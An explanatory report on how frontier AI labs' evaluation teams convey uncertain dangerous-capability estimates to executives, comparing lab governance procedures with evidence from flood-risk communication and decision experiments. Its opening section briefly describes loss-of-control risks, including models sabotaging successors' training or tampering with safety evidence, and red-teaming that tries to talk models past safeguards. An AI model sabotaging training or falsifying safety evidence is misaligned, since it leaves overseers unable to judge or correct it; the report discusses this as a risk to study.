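# Showing AI Lab Leaders the Full Range of Disagreement About Dangerous Capabilities: Evidence from Flood Risk and Risk Communication

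## What do evaluation teams tell lab leaders, and who decides?

At companies that build the most capable AI models, evaluation teams test the models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The teams report to a few executives, who decide whether to continue training a model, use it inside the company or release it. These executives mostly receive dangerous-capability estimates, which are judgments of how far a model could enable catastrophic harm or how likely such harm is. The estimates come from tests, trials and expert opinion, and competent people often reach different estimates for the same model.

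A team can settle such a disagreement itself and report one verdict, such as "low risk" or 7 out of 10, or it can show leaders how far the estimates spread. It is unclear which serves leaders better, and no known experiment has tested this on the leaders of an AI company. The nearest evidence comes from research on how households use information about flood risk, and from experiments in which people work with ranges or with experts who contradict each other. Applying any of it to an AI company takes some inference.

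### Two risks, and the evidence about them

Catastrophic misuse means people using an AI model to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct, whether or not it escapes onto the internet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The near-term concern there about loss of control is that models doing much of the work inside AI companies could sabotage the training of their successors or tamper with the evidence people use to judge their safety. Companies also watch for models that automate AI research, because faster progress could bring all the other dangers before safeguards are ready.

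Evaluators draw on several kinds of evidence. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and a team can run them quickly on every new model. In a human uplift trial, researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how the groups do. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker, for instance by trying to talk a model past its safeguards. Staff surveys ask a company's own engineers how much of their work the model does or how much faster it makes them. In expert forecasts, specialists put a probability on an event that nobody can test directly, such as an attack that kills thousands of people. Companies usually combine these. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring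 a pathogen, and scored it on a public benchmark called LAB-Bench. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

All of this evidence bears only indirectly on what leaders want to know. A model can answer exam questions about virology without being much use to someone working in a laboratory. The accuracy of survey answers depends on how well people judge their own productivity, and METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February report, expressed serious doubts about how the company had interpreted a survey of model use.

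Biology is an example of how the gaps combine. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February, it wrote that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had also supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, especially since stronger models were available by the time such a study finished. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

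### From evidence to a verdict

Executives need an answer they can act on, and most companies get one from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that developers had published by December 2025. A company describes a plausible route to catastrophe, works out what abilities a model would need for someone to follow that route, and writes those down as the threshold. It then compares test results with that description.

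The comparison takes judgment, because the thresholds are mostly written in ordinary words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If 30 percent of novices with the model complete a laboratory task and 20 percent of those without it do, someone still has to decide whether that difference is meaningful. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most developers, but someone has to make the same judgment earlier, when choosing the threshold score.

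Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers but is no easier to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for roughly 81-fold growth (9 × 9). To apply the second test, someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and judge whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the difference. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

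Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also a separate question from how much risk it poses. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its policy, in its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI concluded by 1 September that Astra did have this capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown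 security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections, as it explained in its *Safety overview* (2026). A leader who hears that evaluators "cannot rule out" a capability learns something about their uncertainty, but not how likely they think it is that the model has the capability.

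Anthropic now goes beyond thresholds and publishes risk reports, in which a developer argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose, given their abilities and safeguards. The misalignment part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case from eight claims, most of them graded in words. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, and Anthropic grades their conclusions more weakly, two as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Combining four weaker grades into one stronger grade is reasonable as long as the lines of evidence don't share the same errors, and how far they do is also a matter of judgment.

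This chain ends with an overall label. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A label or number given without its uncertainty is a single-figure summary. The August report discusses uncertainty and has a section on the limits of the analysis. But the misalignment part runs past page 80, so what an executive learns about the doubts depends a good deal on how much of it they read.

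### One report's path through Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure is in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current on the company's website on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The company's own subject specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They then ask colleagues for comments, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders too. They may revise the draft in response.

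The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, along with the internal feedback and any outside feedback that has arrived. These two people decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and make the resulting decisions about development and deployment. After approving the report, they send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after it has been made. They must explicitly approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

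Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but model releases follow their own schedule. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Risk reports therefore serve partly to inform decisions and partly to review past ones. In each report, the company must discuss certain internal deployments since the last one and assess whether they still appear reasonable.

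Under this procedure, the two decision-makers receive the feedback alongside the report, so they can see objections that the drafters rejected. But the policy doesn't prescribe a form for the feedback, so drafters don't have to give a range or record how many colleagues dissented and by how much. According to Claude's review of the report, which Anthropic commissioned and published, senior people argued both for and against the August change of label.

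Under its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to state which key claims they dispute and why. But it is required to commission a full external review only when a report on a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold is heavily redacted, or when the Trust requests one. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Since the board sees the report only after the executives have approved it, these comments would normally come too late for the executives' decision. Anthropic intends to work toward finishing external review before the board and the Trust do their reviews, but that would still be after the executives' decision.

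Published reviews have taken longer than 30 days. Anthropic released its Risk Report on 14 August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, and METR's review of the automated-research section followed on 5 November.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group sits between the evaluators and the executives. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, this group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. It can recommend approving deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development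 as well.

The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision and can reject the group's recommendation. The wording allows executives to release a model over the group's objection or hold back one it would have approved. A safety and security committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI's leaders act mainly on the group's recommendation, while Anthropic's two decision-makers get less processed material, the specialists' report and the comments on it.

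OpenAI is changing these rules. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels described in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still used the existing thresholds for Astra in September. In July the company had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given biology and cyber to separate owners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, though OpenAI disputes this account. The same article pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision to slow Astra down, so outsiders know only who may make such decisions under the published procedure.

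Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sorts them into misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. In the version METR examined in December 2025, the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, so evaluators applying this threshold need to estimate how likely an attack is as well as what the model can do. Under the framework's February 2025 edition, when a model came near one of these levels, internal governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council had to approve the response. Anthropic gives this decision to two named officers instead.

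### Imprecision, conflict and chance

In all three companies, a few people act on estimates that others prepare, and those estimates can be uncertain in ways that call for different responses. Suppose leaders want to know how likely a novice is to complete a hazardous laboratory procedure with a model's help, and they ask two evaluation teams.

Both teams might answer "between 10 and 40 percent". This is imprecision, because they agree on the same wide range. Or one team might answer 10 percent and the other 40. This is conflict, because each gives a definite estimate and the estimates differ. Or both teams might know from many trials that novices succeed 25 percent of the time, so they are uncertain only about which attempts will succeed. This is chance variation. When a team gives a range, it helps to say how probable it is that the true value lies within it, since being half sure of "10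 to 40" is quite different from being 95 percent sure.

A report could give "25 percent" in all three cases, as the midpoint of the shared range, the mean of the conflicting answers or the known success rate. The mean is a pooled estimate, one figure computed from several people's or models' estimates. A leader who sees only the 25 can't tell which case applies, and each calls for a different response. With imprecision, the obvious step is to fund more testing. With conflict, it makes sense to ask the teams why they differ, since one may have used a weaker version of the model or noticed something the other missed. With chance variation, more testing would add little, and the number of attempts matters more. Four independent tries at 25 percent give a 68 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75⁴), so limiting access may do more good than further study.

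Real cases can involve both imprecision and conflict. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain how to put it together. That is closer to imprecision than to conflict. But the same week also brought conflict over the same subject. Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thought that the company had already crossed it.

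Cotra's post also shows how much an estimate can depend on the model behind it. She estimates that if AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must be speeding up the discovery of better algorithms two- to threefold. She squares this to get a four- to ninefold speed-up of researchers' labor, because she assumes that labor and computing power for experiments are about equally important. Someone who weighted them differently would get a different range from the same observations. Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or its inputs. Much of what evaluators tell leaders about catastrophic risk is probably deeply uncertain in this sense.

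### What it means to help a leader

Studies of risk communication measure different things, so whether a fuller report "helps" depends on the measure. Here the word covers understanding, choice and trust, each compared with what a single-figure summary would have achieved. Readers should come away with an accurate idea of the evidence, including how much of it is in dispute, and make better choices. They should also trust the source as much as it deserves, which means trusting a careless evaluation team less.

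A leader's understanding, decisions and trust in the evaluators don't always improve together. An executive might describe the spread of estimates perfectly and still release the model on the date already planned. Another might see only the label "high" and rightly order stronger safeguards without knowing that half the evaluators disagreed. Leaders can also trust evaluators too little or too much. A team that reports a wide spread may look less competent than one that offers a confident figure, even when the spread more accurately reflects what anyone knows. Giving a range can also make a guess seem more precise than it is.

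Choice is the hardest of these to assess in an AI company. An experimenter can set the odds and payoffs and work out which option was best. If a company releases a dangerous model and no disaster follows, it may have decided well or may have been lucky, and because disasters are so rare, the outcome is weak evidence either way. It is fairer to judge whether the decision made sense given what the evaluators could have told the leaders at the time.

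## What is known about people who rely on a single flood-risk figure?

Home buyers, insurers and city engineers often act on a single figure for flood risk, much as an AI company's executives may act on a single label for a model. Their choices are easier to study than the executives' because they make millions of them and there are records of what they spend. But researchers have mostly studied what people do with a single figure, and have hardly ever given a second group a range for comparison.

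### A line on a map and a score out of ten

In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes official flood maps that divide land into zones, which give homeowners close to a yes-or-no answer about whether their house will flood. The most important line surrounds the Special Flood Hazard Area, where the chance of a flood is supposed to be at least 1 percent in any year. A 1 percent annual chance adds up to about 26 percent over a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). Owners inside the line must buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage, and owners just outside it don't have to. The line doesn't distinguish between a house that barely qualifies and one that floods every few years.

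The First Street Foundation, which models climate risk, gives nearly every American home a Flood Factor score from 1 to 10. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) explains that a 1 means "minimal" risk, 5 and 6 mean "major", and 9 and 10 mean "extreme". Unlike FEMA's maps, the score covers heavy rain and future climate change. It combines how likely the property is to flood over 30 years with how severe the flooding would be, so a home that often floods a little could score about the same as one that rarely floods but floods deeply. First Street publishes the scores without confidence intervals.

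Cooper, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information*, reviewed both products and several academic studies. They drew up a list of ten desirable features from the literature on climate information, including open code, property-level detail, simplicity and a proper account of uncertainty, and checked which products had them. They found little transparency and limited attention to uncertainty, and argued that such shortcomings can lead to poor decisions. One illustration shows a house that is in FEMA's 500-year zone, which means at least a 0.2 percent chance of flooding a year, and is also labelled "extreme risk" in First Street's style.

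Cooper and colleagues reviewed products but did not observe anyone using them to make a decision. They wrote that the influence of different visual styles on decisions is "unknown". They also wrote that technical details of how a product works may confuse users or make them lose trust in it, which is a reason for caution about fuller reports. The review cites one experiment with users, who were worse at picking out the less hazardous houses from a map than from a graph or table. That experiment compared formats, and neither it nor the rest of the review shows that leaving out uncertainty misleads people.

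### How much one estimate can hide

Relying on a single figure does little harm if every competent modeler would give roughly the same one. To check whether they would, three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia compared First Street's estimates with those of CoreLogic, a large commercial modeler, for about 83 million single-family homes (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026, *Model Risk in Physical Risk Models*). Both companies estimate a home's average annual loss, which is the average damage expected per year.

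The two modelers' average estimates are very close. CoreLogic puts the mean flood loss at 5.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the cost of rebuilding the home, and First Street puts it at 5.8. But their estimates for the same home differ by 9.0 basis points on average, or about $222 a year, which is more than either modeler's mean loss. This can happen when they assign the losses to different houses. Because losses can't be negative, the average gap could be at most 11.3 basis points (5.5 + 5.8), and only if the two never assigned a loss to the same house. The actual gap is about 80 percent of that maximum.

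The two sets of flood estimates have a correlation of 0.20 for individual homes, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The correlation rises to 0.34 for neighborhood averages and 0.53 for counties, so even someone who only wants to avoid risky areas would reach rather different conclusions depending on which set they used. Estimates of hurricane wind risk agree much more closely, with a correlation of 0.71 for individual homes. Flood risk depends more on details of the property, such as the height of the first floor, and modelers can differ on both how deep the water will get and how much damage a given depth does.

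The median gap between the two modelers' estimates is close to zero, because both assign little or no flood loss to most houses. But for one home in a hundred the gap is about $5,000 a year or more, and an owner who has seen only one estimate can't know that their home is one of these.

The gap between First Street's and CoreLogic's figures mostly reflects disagreement between the modelers rather than imprecision in either estimate. First Street gives a range for flood losses, and the economists used its midpoint. But that range covers only uncertainty about how much damage a given depth of water causes, so it may not contain CoreLogic's figure, which may rest on different assumptions about where the water goes. One modeler's range can therefore leave out much of the disagreement between modelers, and a buyer who saw it might feel better informed than they were.

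### What insurers and buyers do with the figure

Insurers are professionals with good reason to care about this disagreement, so one might expect them to charge for it. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues tested this with 9.5 million home insurance policies active in June 2024. They looked only at hurricane wind and wildfire, because standard home insurance doesn't cover floods. If insurers priced in the disagreement, a home on which the modelers disagreed should cost more to insure than one with the same average estimate and no disagreement, regardless of which modeler gave the higher estimate.

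Premiums depended on which modeler gave the higher estimate. Compared with homes on which the two roughly agreed, premiums were about 1.8 percent higher when CoreLogic's estimate was higher and about 1.4 percent lower when First Street's was. Premiums were also almost ten times as sensitive to CoreLogic's estimates as to First Street's. Insurers seem to follow CoreLogic and mostly ignore First Street, so they also mostly ignore the disagreement between the two.

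These are correlations, and the economists don't claim more than that. The study takes no position on whose model is better, so insurers might have good reasons to trust CoreLogic. The economists also discuss an earlier study by Heitfield, which found higher premiums in Florida where hurricane models disagreed more, so some insurers may account for disagreement where it is large and familiar. Still, the national result is a reason not to assume that experts with money at stake will look for a second estimate.

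The best evidence of how home buyers respond to FEMA's line comes from house prices. *Potential Benefits in Remapping the Special Flood Hazard Area* (Pollack, Wrenn and colleagues, 2023) compared sales of homes close to the line on both sides, and used First Street's model to identify which homes faced at least a 1 percent annual chance of flooding. Away from the coast, homes inside the zone sold for 2.3 to 3.1 percent less. The discount extended to homes in the zone that didn't face that level of risk according to the model. Homes outside the zone that did face it sold at little or no discount, at least in states where sellers don't have to disclose past flooding.

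The flood-zone line is a crude summary of risk, and it seems likely to distort prices by leading buyers to mark down some safe houses and overpay for some dangerous ones. The size of the error is much less certain, for two reasons. Buyers inside the line usually have to buy insurance, so they would pay less even for a house they knew was safe. The study also uses First Street's model to judge which homes are really at risk, and CoreLogic often disagrees with that model about individual homes. The clearest improvement in the data came from adding a different kind of information. Where sellers had to disclose past floods, homes inside the zone sold at a discount of 4.2 percent, compared with 1.9 percent elsewhere.

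### The Redfin experiment

A single score may still be useful. In late 2020 the real-estate company Redfin ran a randomized experiment, later analyzed by Fairweather and colleagues, that enrolled 17.5 million users of its website and app over about three months. Half of them saw an extra section on each property's page with its Flood Factor and its chance of flooding over periods of up to 30 years. The other half saw no flood information. Redfin didn't advertise the new section, placed it about two-thirds of the way down the page and didn't let users filter homes by score.

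Among Redfin users who had been looking at high-risk homes, those who could see a flood score were viewing homes with 12 percent less flood risk after two months than the comparison group was. The homes they made offers on had flood scores about 57 percent lower. They kept looking for the same price, size and number of bedrooms, but gave up some neighborhood amenities. They also took about 7 percent less time to find a home and make an offer. Users who had been looking at low-risk homes hardly changed their searches, and seeing the score didn't change how likely people were to tour a house, make an offer or buy one through Redfin.

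The score had a large effect in zip codes where it varied a lot from house to house, and so helped people choose, but no effect where it was nearly uniform. Users responded similarly at all income levels and in both Republican and Democratic counties, which is some reassurance that people won't dismiss a climate-based figure for political reasons.

The scores also affected sale prices. By chance, some homes had more viewers who could see the scores than others, and the researchers used this variation to estimate the effect. A high-risk home sold for about $7,000, or 1.7 percent, less if every Redfin user viewing it could see its score than if none could. Less risky homes sold for around $4,000 more. Redfin's enrolled users were only a small part of the market, so the researchers scaled the result up linearly and estimated a 21 percent drop if all buyers had the information. The 1.7 percent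 figure is much more reliable, because the 21 percent figure depends on a large extrapolation.

Compared with no information, a simple score changed real home-buying decisions. This is the strongest evidence for single-figure summaries, and it comes from a better design than most of the evidence against them. But no group in the experiment saw a range or a second modeler's estimate, so it can't show whether either would have worked better. The experiment also measured success with the same score it showed people. Buyers moved toward homes that First Street rates as safer, but First Street's loss estimates correlate only weakly with CoreLogic's, so buyers may have reduced their risk much less by CoreLogic's estimates.

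Redfin gave the scores to all its users after the experiment, and other property sites adopted them. Zillow did too, but removed them from its listings in late 2025, after the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies it with listings, questioned their accuracy. It kept a link to First Street's website. As the Redfin price results show, sellers of high-risk homes have a reason to dislike the scores whether or not they are accurate. But a lone score is also hard to defend for a particular house when another respected modeler might put the risk near zero. Removing the scores left buyers with no figure on the listing itself. Zillow could instead have added a second estimate beside the first. First Street's own site did roughly this when Cooper and colleagues reviewed it, by letting users compare a property's score with its FEMA designation.

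### Why the best guess can give the wrong height

Redfin's users were choosing among houses, but an owner who already lives on a floodplain has to decide whether to raise the house and by how much. *Neglecting Uncertainties Biases House-Elevation Decisions to Manage Riverine Flood Risks* (Zarekarizi, Srikrishnan and Keller, 2020) examines this decision for an imaginary house in Selinsgrove, Pennsylvania. The house is worth $300,000 and has an area of 1,500 square feet. Its lowest floor is four feet below the level of the 100-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year.

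For each possible height, the researchers add the cost of raising the house to the expected flood damage over its lifetime, discounted to today's money. The best height is the one with the lowest total. The four uncertain inputs are how often floods of each depth occur, how much damage a given depth does, how long the house will stand and what discount rate to use.

They first do the calculation with one value for each input, using the most probable flood parameters, FEMA's standard damage curve, a life of 30 years and a discount rate of 4 percent a year. The answer is to leave the house where it is, because the damage avoided never repays the cost of the work.

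Then they repeat the calculation with many combinations of values, drawn from the plausible range of each input, and average the total cost for each height over all the combinations. The best choice is now to raise the house by 8.8 feet.

The answer changes because the errors don't cancel. In an invented example, raising a house costs $150,000 and would prevent all future flood damage, which is equally likely to be $60,000, $100,000 or $320,000. Someone who plans for the middle value would not raise the house, but the average damage is $160,000, so raising it saves money on average. Flood estimates are lopsided in the same way, because the danger can be far above the best guess but only somewhat below it.

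Discounting has a similar effect. Flood damage of $100 in 50 years is worth about $14 today at a discount rate of 4 percent. If the rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 percent, the average present value is about $21, even though the average rate is still 4 percent. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the present value of damage from distant floods.

FEMA advises raising this house by at least 5.5 feet. The three options compare as follows in Zarekarizi and colleagues' full calculation, with their totals converted to dollars.

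| Choice | Cost of the work | Expected total cost | Chance of at least one flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the house as it is | $0 | about $204,000 | 84% |
| Raise it 5.5 feet (FEMA's minimum) | about $145,000 | about $195,000 | 40% |
| Raise it 8.8 feet | about $152,000 | about $177,000 | 22% |

Most of the expense of raising a house comes from lifting it at all. Raising it the last 3.3 feet adds only about $7,000 and nearly halves the chance of a flood.

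Accounting for uncertainty can mean raising a house more or less than FEMA recommends. The researchers repeated the exercise for 1,000 imaginary houses of different sizes, values and elevations. The best height was above FEMA's recommendation for 68 percent of them, but for about 23 percent it was best not to raise the house at all, although FEMA advised raising it. FEMA's recommendation passed a cost-benefit test for only 38 percent of the houses.

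Part of the jump from zero to 8.8 feet comes from a better central estimate of the house's lifetime, not from the spread. The simple calculation assumes that the house lasts 30 years, while the full one uses a distribution with a mean of 61, and a longer life means more floods to avoid. The full calculation also leaves out climate change and uses building costs from Louisiana. The direction of the result is probably right, since lopsided flood risks and uncertain discount rates both raise expected damage, but the study doesn't report how much of the 8.8 feet would remain if both calculations used the same average lifetime.

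The study also leaves open whether showing people ranges helps, because it shows only that whoever does the calculation has to include the uncertainty. The analyst could include it and give the owner a single figure, "8.8 feet", and the owner would do just as well as if they had seen every distribution. Similarly, an AI evaluation team could weigh the full spread of expert opinion and then recommend one safeguard.

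This works as long as the analyst knows what the owner wants. The 8.8-foot figure is for an owner who wants the lowest expected cost. An owner who dreads flooding might go higher, and one who can't afford the $152,000 needs to know what they would risk by waiting. The researchers checked how often each choice met three goals at once: benefits greater than costs, a total cost of no more than three-quarters of the house's value, and at least an even chance of never flooding. The option with the lowest expected cost met all three in only 37 percent of the futures they sampled. An owner who hears only "8.8 feet" would probably be surprised by that.

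### Grand Forks, 1997

The best-documented case of a community relying on one flood figure is Grand Forks, North Dakota, on the Red River. On 28 February 1997, the National Weather Service issued an early outlook for a spring crest of 49 feet. The levee was meant to protect against a crest of at most 52 feet, according to a resident's recollections in Athenium's *Extreme weather moments red river flood* (2020). That seemed to leave three feet to spare. The river reached 54.35 feet (National Weather Service, *Forecasting Methodology*). The flooding killed nobody directly, but it caused about $3.6 billion in damage around Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, across the river (National Weather Service, *Executive Summary*).

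*Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999) examined the role of forecasts and who was responsible for what. In its analysis, which the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century* reproduces, people "anchored" on the outlook of 49 feet. Some took it as exact and others as a maximum, and those who allowed for error guessed that it could be off by anything from one foot to six. The levee was 52 feet high, so someone who added one foot to the outlook would have thought the town was safe, while someone who added six would have expected it to flood.

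The National Weather Service's own review, *Service Delivery*, explains how people came to rely on the number. The outlook contained two figures, a lower one that assumed no more rain or snow and a higher one, 49 feet, that assumed a normal amount. In 12 years of outlooks for East Grand Forks, the river had reached or passed the higher figure six times, so the chance of a worse flood was about even. But the outlook attached no probabilities to the two figures, and many users took them for a minimum and a maximum.

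Repetition made the figure seem more certain. The March outlook gave the same value as February's, and after a blizzard on 5 and 6 April the agency kept citing it for another week while it worked out how the new snow would affect the flood. The figure was also reassuringly familiar, at only 0.2 feet above the record set in 1979 by a flood the city had survived.

The forecasts then rose in steps to 50 feet on 14 April, 52 on 17 April and 54 on 18 April, and none came with a numerical measure of uncertainty, according to a case study by the National Academies. The forecasters had the amount of water about right, but the curve they used to convert the river's flow into its height turned out to be inaccurate as the water neared and then passed the old record. Each new figure led people to plan for just one more foot of emergency levee, until it was too late to move resources to the places they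 could still have saved.

Not everyone took the forecast literally. According to the National Weather Service's timeline, the Army Corps of Engineers alerted its crews on 16 April to raise the top of the levee to 54 feet, when the forecast was still 50 feet. The river rose about four inches above even that four-foot margin. A stated range would therefore have helped the engineers only if it had been wide enough to include that level, and forecasters tend to have little data on how wide a range should be when a river is about to break its record.

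According to the review, the agency's forecasts and briefings generally included words of caution, but many users still came away with a false sense of precision. A later study, *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, found that forecasters communicated the uncertainty poorly and decision-makers misunderstood it. The review recommended that the agency work toward publishing the probability that a river would exceed a given height. A Weather Service official told MPR News in *Lessons from the flood* (2007) that forecasters were stating their uncertainty in stronger terms by the flood's tenth anniversary.

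It is hard to say whether people in Grand Forks would have used a range well, and they disagreed about whether they wanted one. When the reviewers asked, some wanted a range of possible crests and others wanted a single best estimate. Some would have accepted a range only if it were narrow, such as two feet wide. A two-foot range centered on a forecast of 50 feet would have missed the actual crest by more than three feet. Others said they would use only the highest value, and a few wanted a full set of probabilities. The reviewers were also divided, and the only specific change they felt able to recommend immediately was for forecasts to include the river's flow as well as its height.

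## Do people decide better with a range than with one number?

Psychologists test whether a range helps by giving one group of people a single figure, giving another group the same figure with its uncertainty, and seeing which group does better in a game, a comparison nobody could make in Grand Forks. The group shown the uncertainty usually does better. But most of the games involve ordinary frosts, temperatures and buses, and the few experiments on rare, severe events are less encouraging.

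Some people in these experiments saw a range, some saw the probability of the one event they cared about, and some saw a picture of the whole distribution, which shows every possible value and how likely each is. In each case the uncertainty came from a single source, but Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) point out in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* that people often have several forecasts that rest on different assumptions.

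### Salting the roads

Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington adapted a game about salting roads that Mark Roulston and colleagues devised in 2006. Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published the main result from their version in 2012, and LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes it in full. Students played a manager who had to keep a town's roads free of ice for 120 winter nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17 percent (1,000 ÷ 6,000). Players who finished with enough virtual money earned a few real dollars.

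All 304 students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of frost as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The fourth group got a recommendation based on the 17 percent rule, but no probability. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so that luck didn't affect the score, and compared that cost with the expected cost of the best choice.

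Players who saw only the temperature lost about $330 a night more than they had to, compared with $223 for those who saw a percentage and $205 for those who saw a number of days. The gap between the temperature and percentage groups is fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual players differed).

The group that got recommendations lost $293 a night and did not do significantly better than the group that got only the temperature. That is a problem for the idea that an analyst can weigh all the uncertainty and pass on only the conclusion, as in the house-raising example, because this works only if the client follows the advice. When the chance of frost was between 17 and 23 percent, the computer recommended salting, but players ignored it about half the time. There was no frost on roughly four out of five such nights, so the advice must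 often have looked wrong.

These figures come only from players who started with fairly accurate forecasts, which were off by 3.3°F on average. The format made no significant difference for the other players, whose early forecasts were off by twice as much, even after the forecasts improved. LeClerc also left half the nights out of this analysis because many players had run out of virtual money by the last month. In a later version of the game with 286 players, those who saw probabilities again did better on ordinary nights than those who saw only the temperature, but by a smaller margin of about $51 a night. Stating the probability seems to improve everyday choices, though perhaps not for people who have already seen the forecaster make large errors.

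### Catching a bus

LeClerc's players saw a probability for one event rather than a range. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested ranges alongside several other displays. They asked 408 people online to decide when to leave for a bus stop, 40 times in a row. Participants earned coins, worth real money, for time at home or at a festival before the trip and for time at their destination. They lost coins for every minute they waited at the stop.

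Some participants saw only the bus's most likely arrival time. Others saw one of nine displays of uncertainty, including the quantile dotplot, which shows the distribution of possible arrival times as dots that people can count. With 50 dots, each dot stands for a 2 percent chance that the bus will come at that time. If three dots fall earlier than you plan to reach the stop, you have a 6 percent chance of missing the bus.

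On average, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97 percent of the best possible payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only an arrival time (plausible range 2 to 8 points). Their choices also varied less, so the display probably helped the weakest decision-makers too.

The plain range did much worse. Its bars showed the intervals in which the bus had a 50 percent and a 95 percent chance of arriving, and many people who used it were still making poor choices in the last rounds. A sentence giving the time after which the bus had an 85 percent chance of arriving was no better, but similar sentences using 60 or 99 percent worked nearly as well as a plot with 20 dots. Fernandes and colleagues think such sentences are inflexible because they give only one probability, which may not be the one the reader needs. Someone going to an important meeting may want to be 99 percent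 sure of catching the bus, while someone meeting friends might accept 85 percent.

A range can be enough when the decision depends on one known value. In three experiments, Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, gave some participants a temperature forecast with a range that had an 80 percent chance of containing the real temperature. Participants had to decide, for example, whether to issue a freeze warning, so they could check whether 32°F was inside the range. Those who saw the range made better decisions than people who saw one temperature, were better at spotting unreliable forecasts, and expected a narrower spread of temperatures. People who see a single number assume that it could be wrong, and in this case they overestimated the uncertainty.

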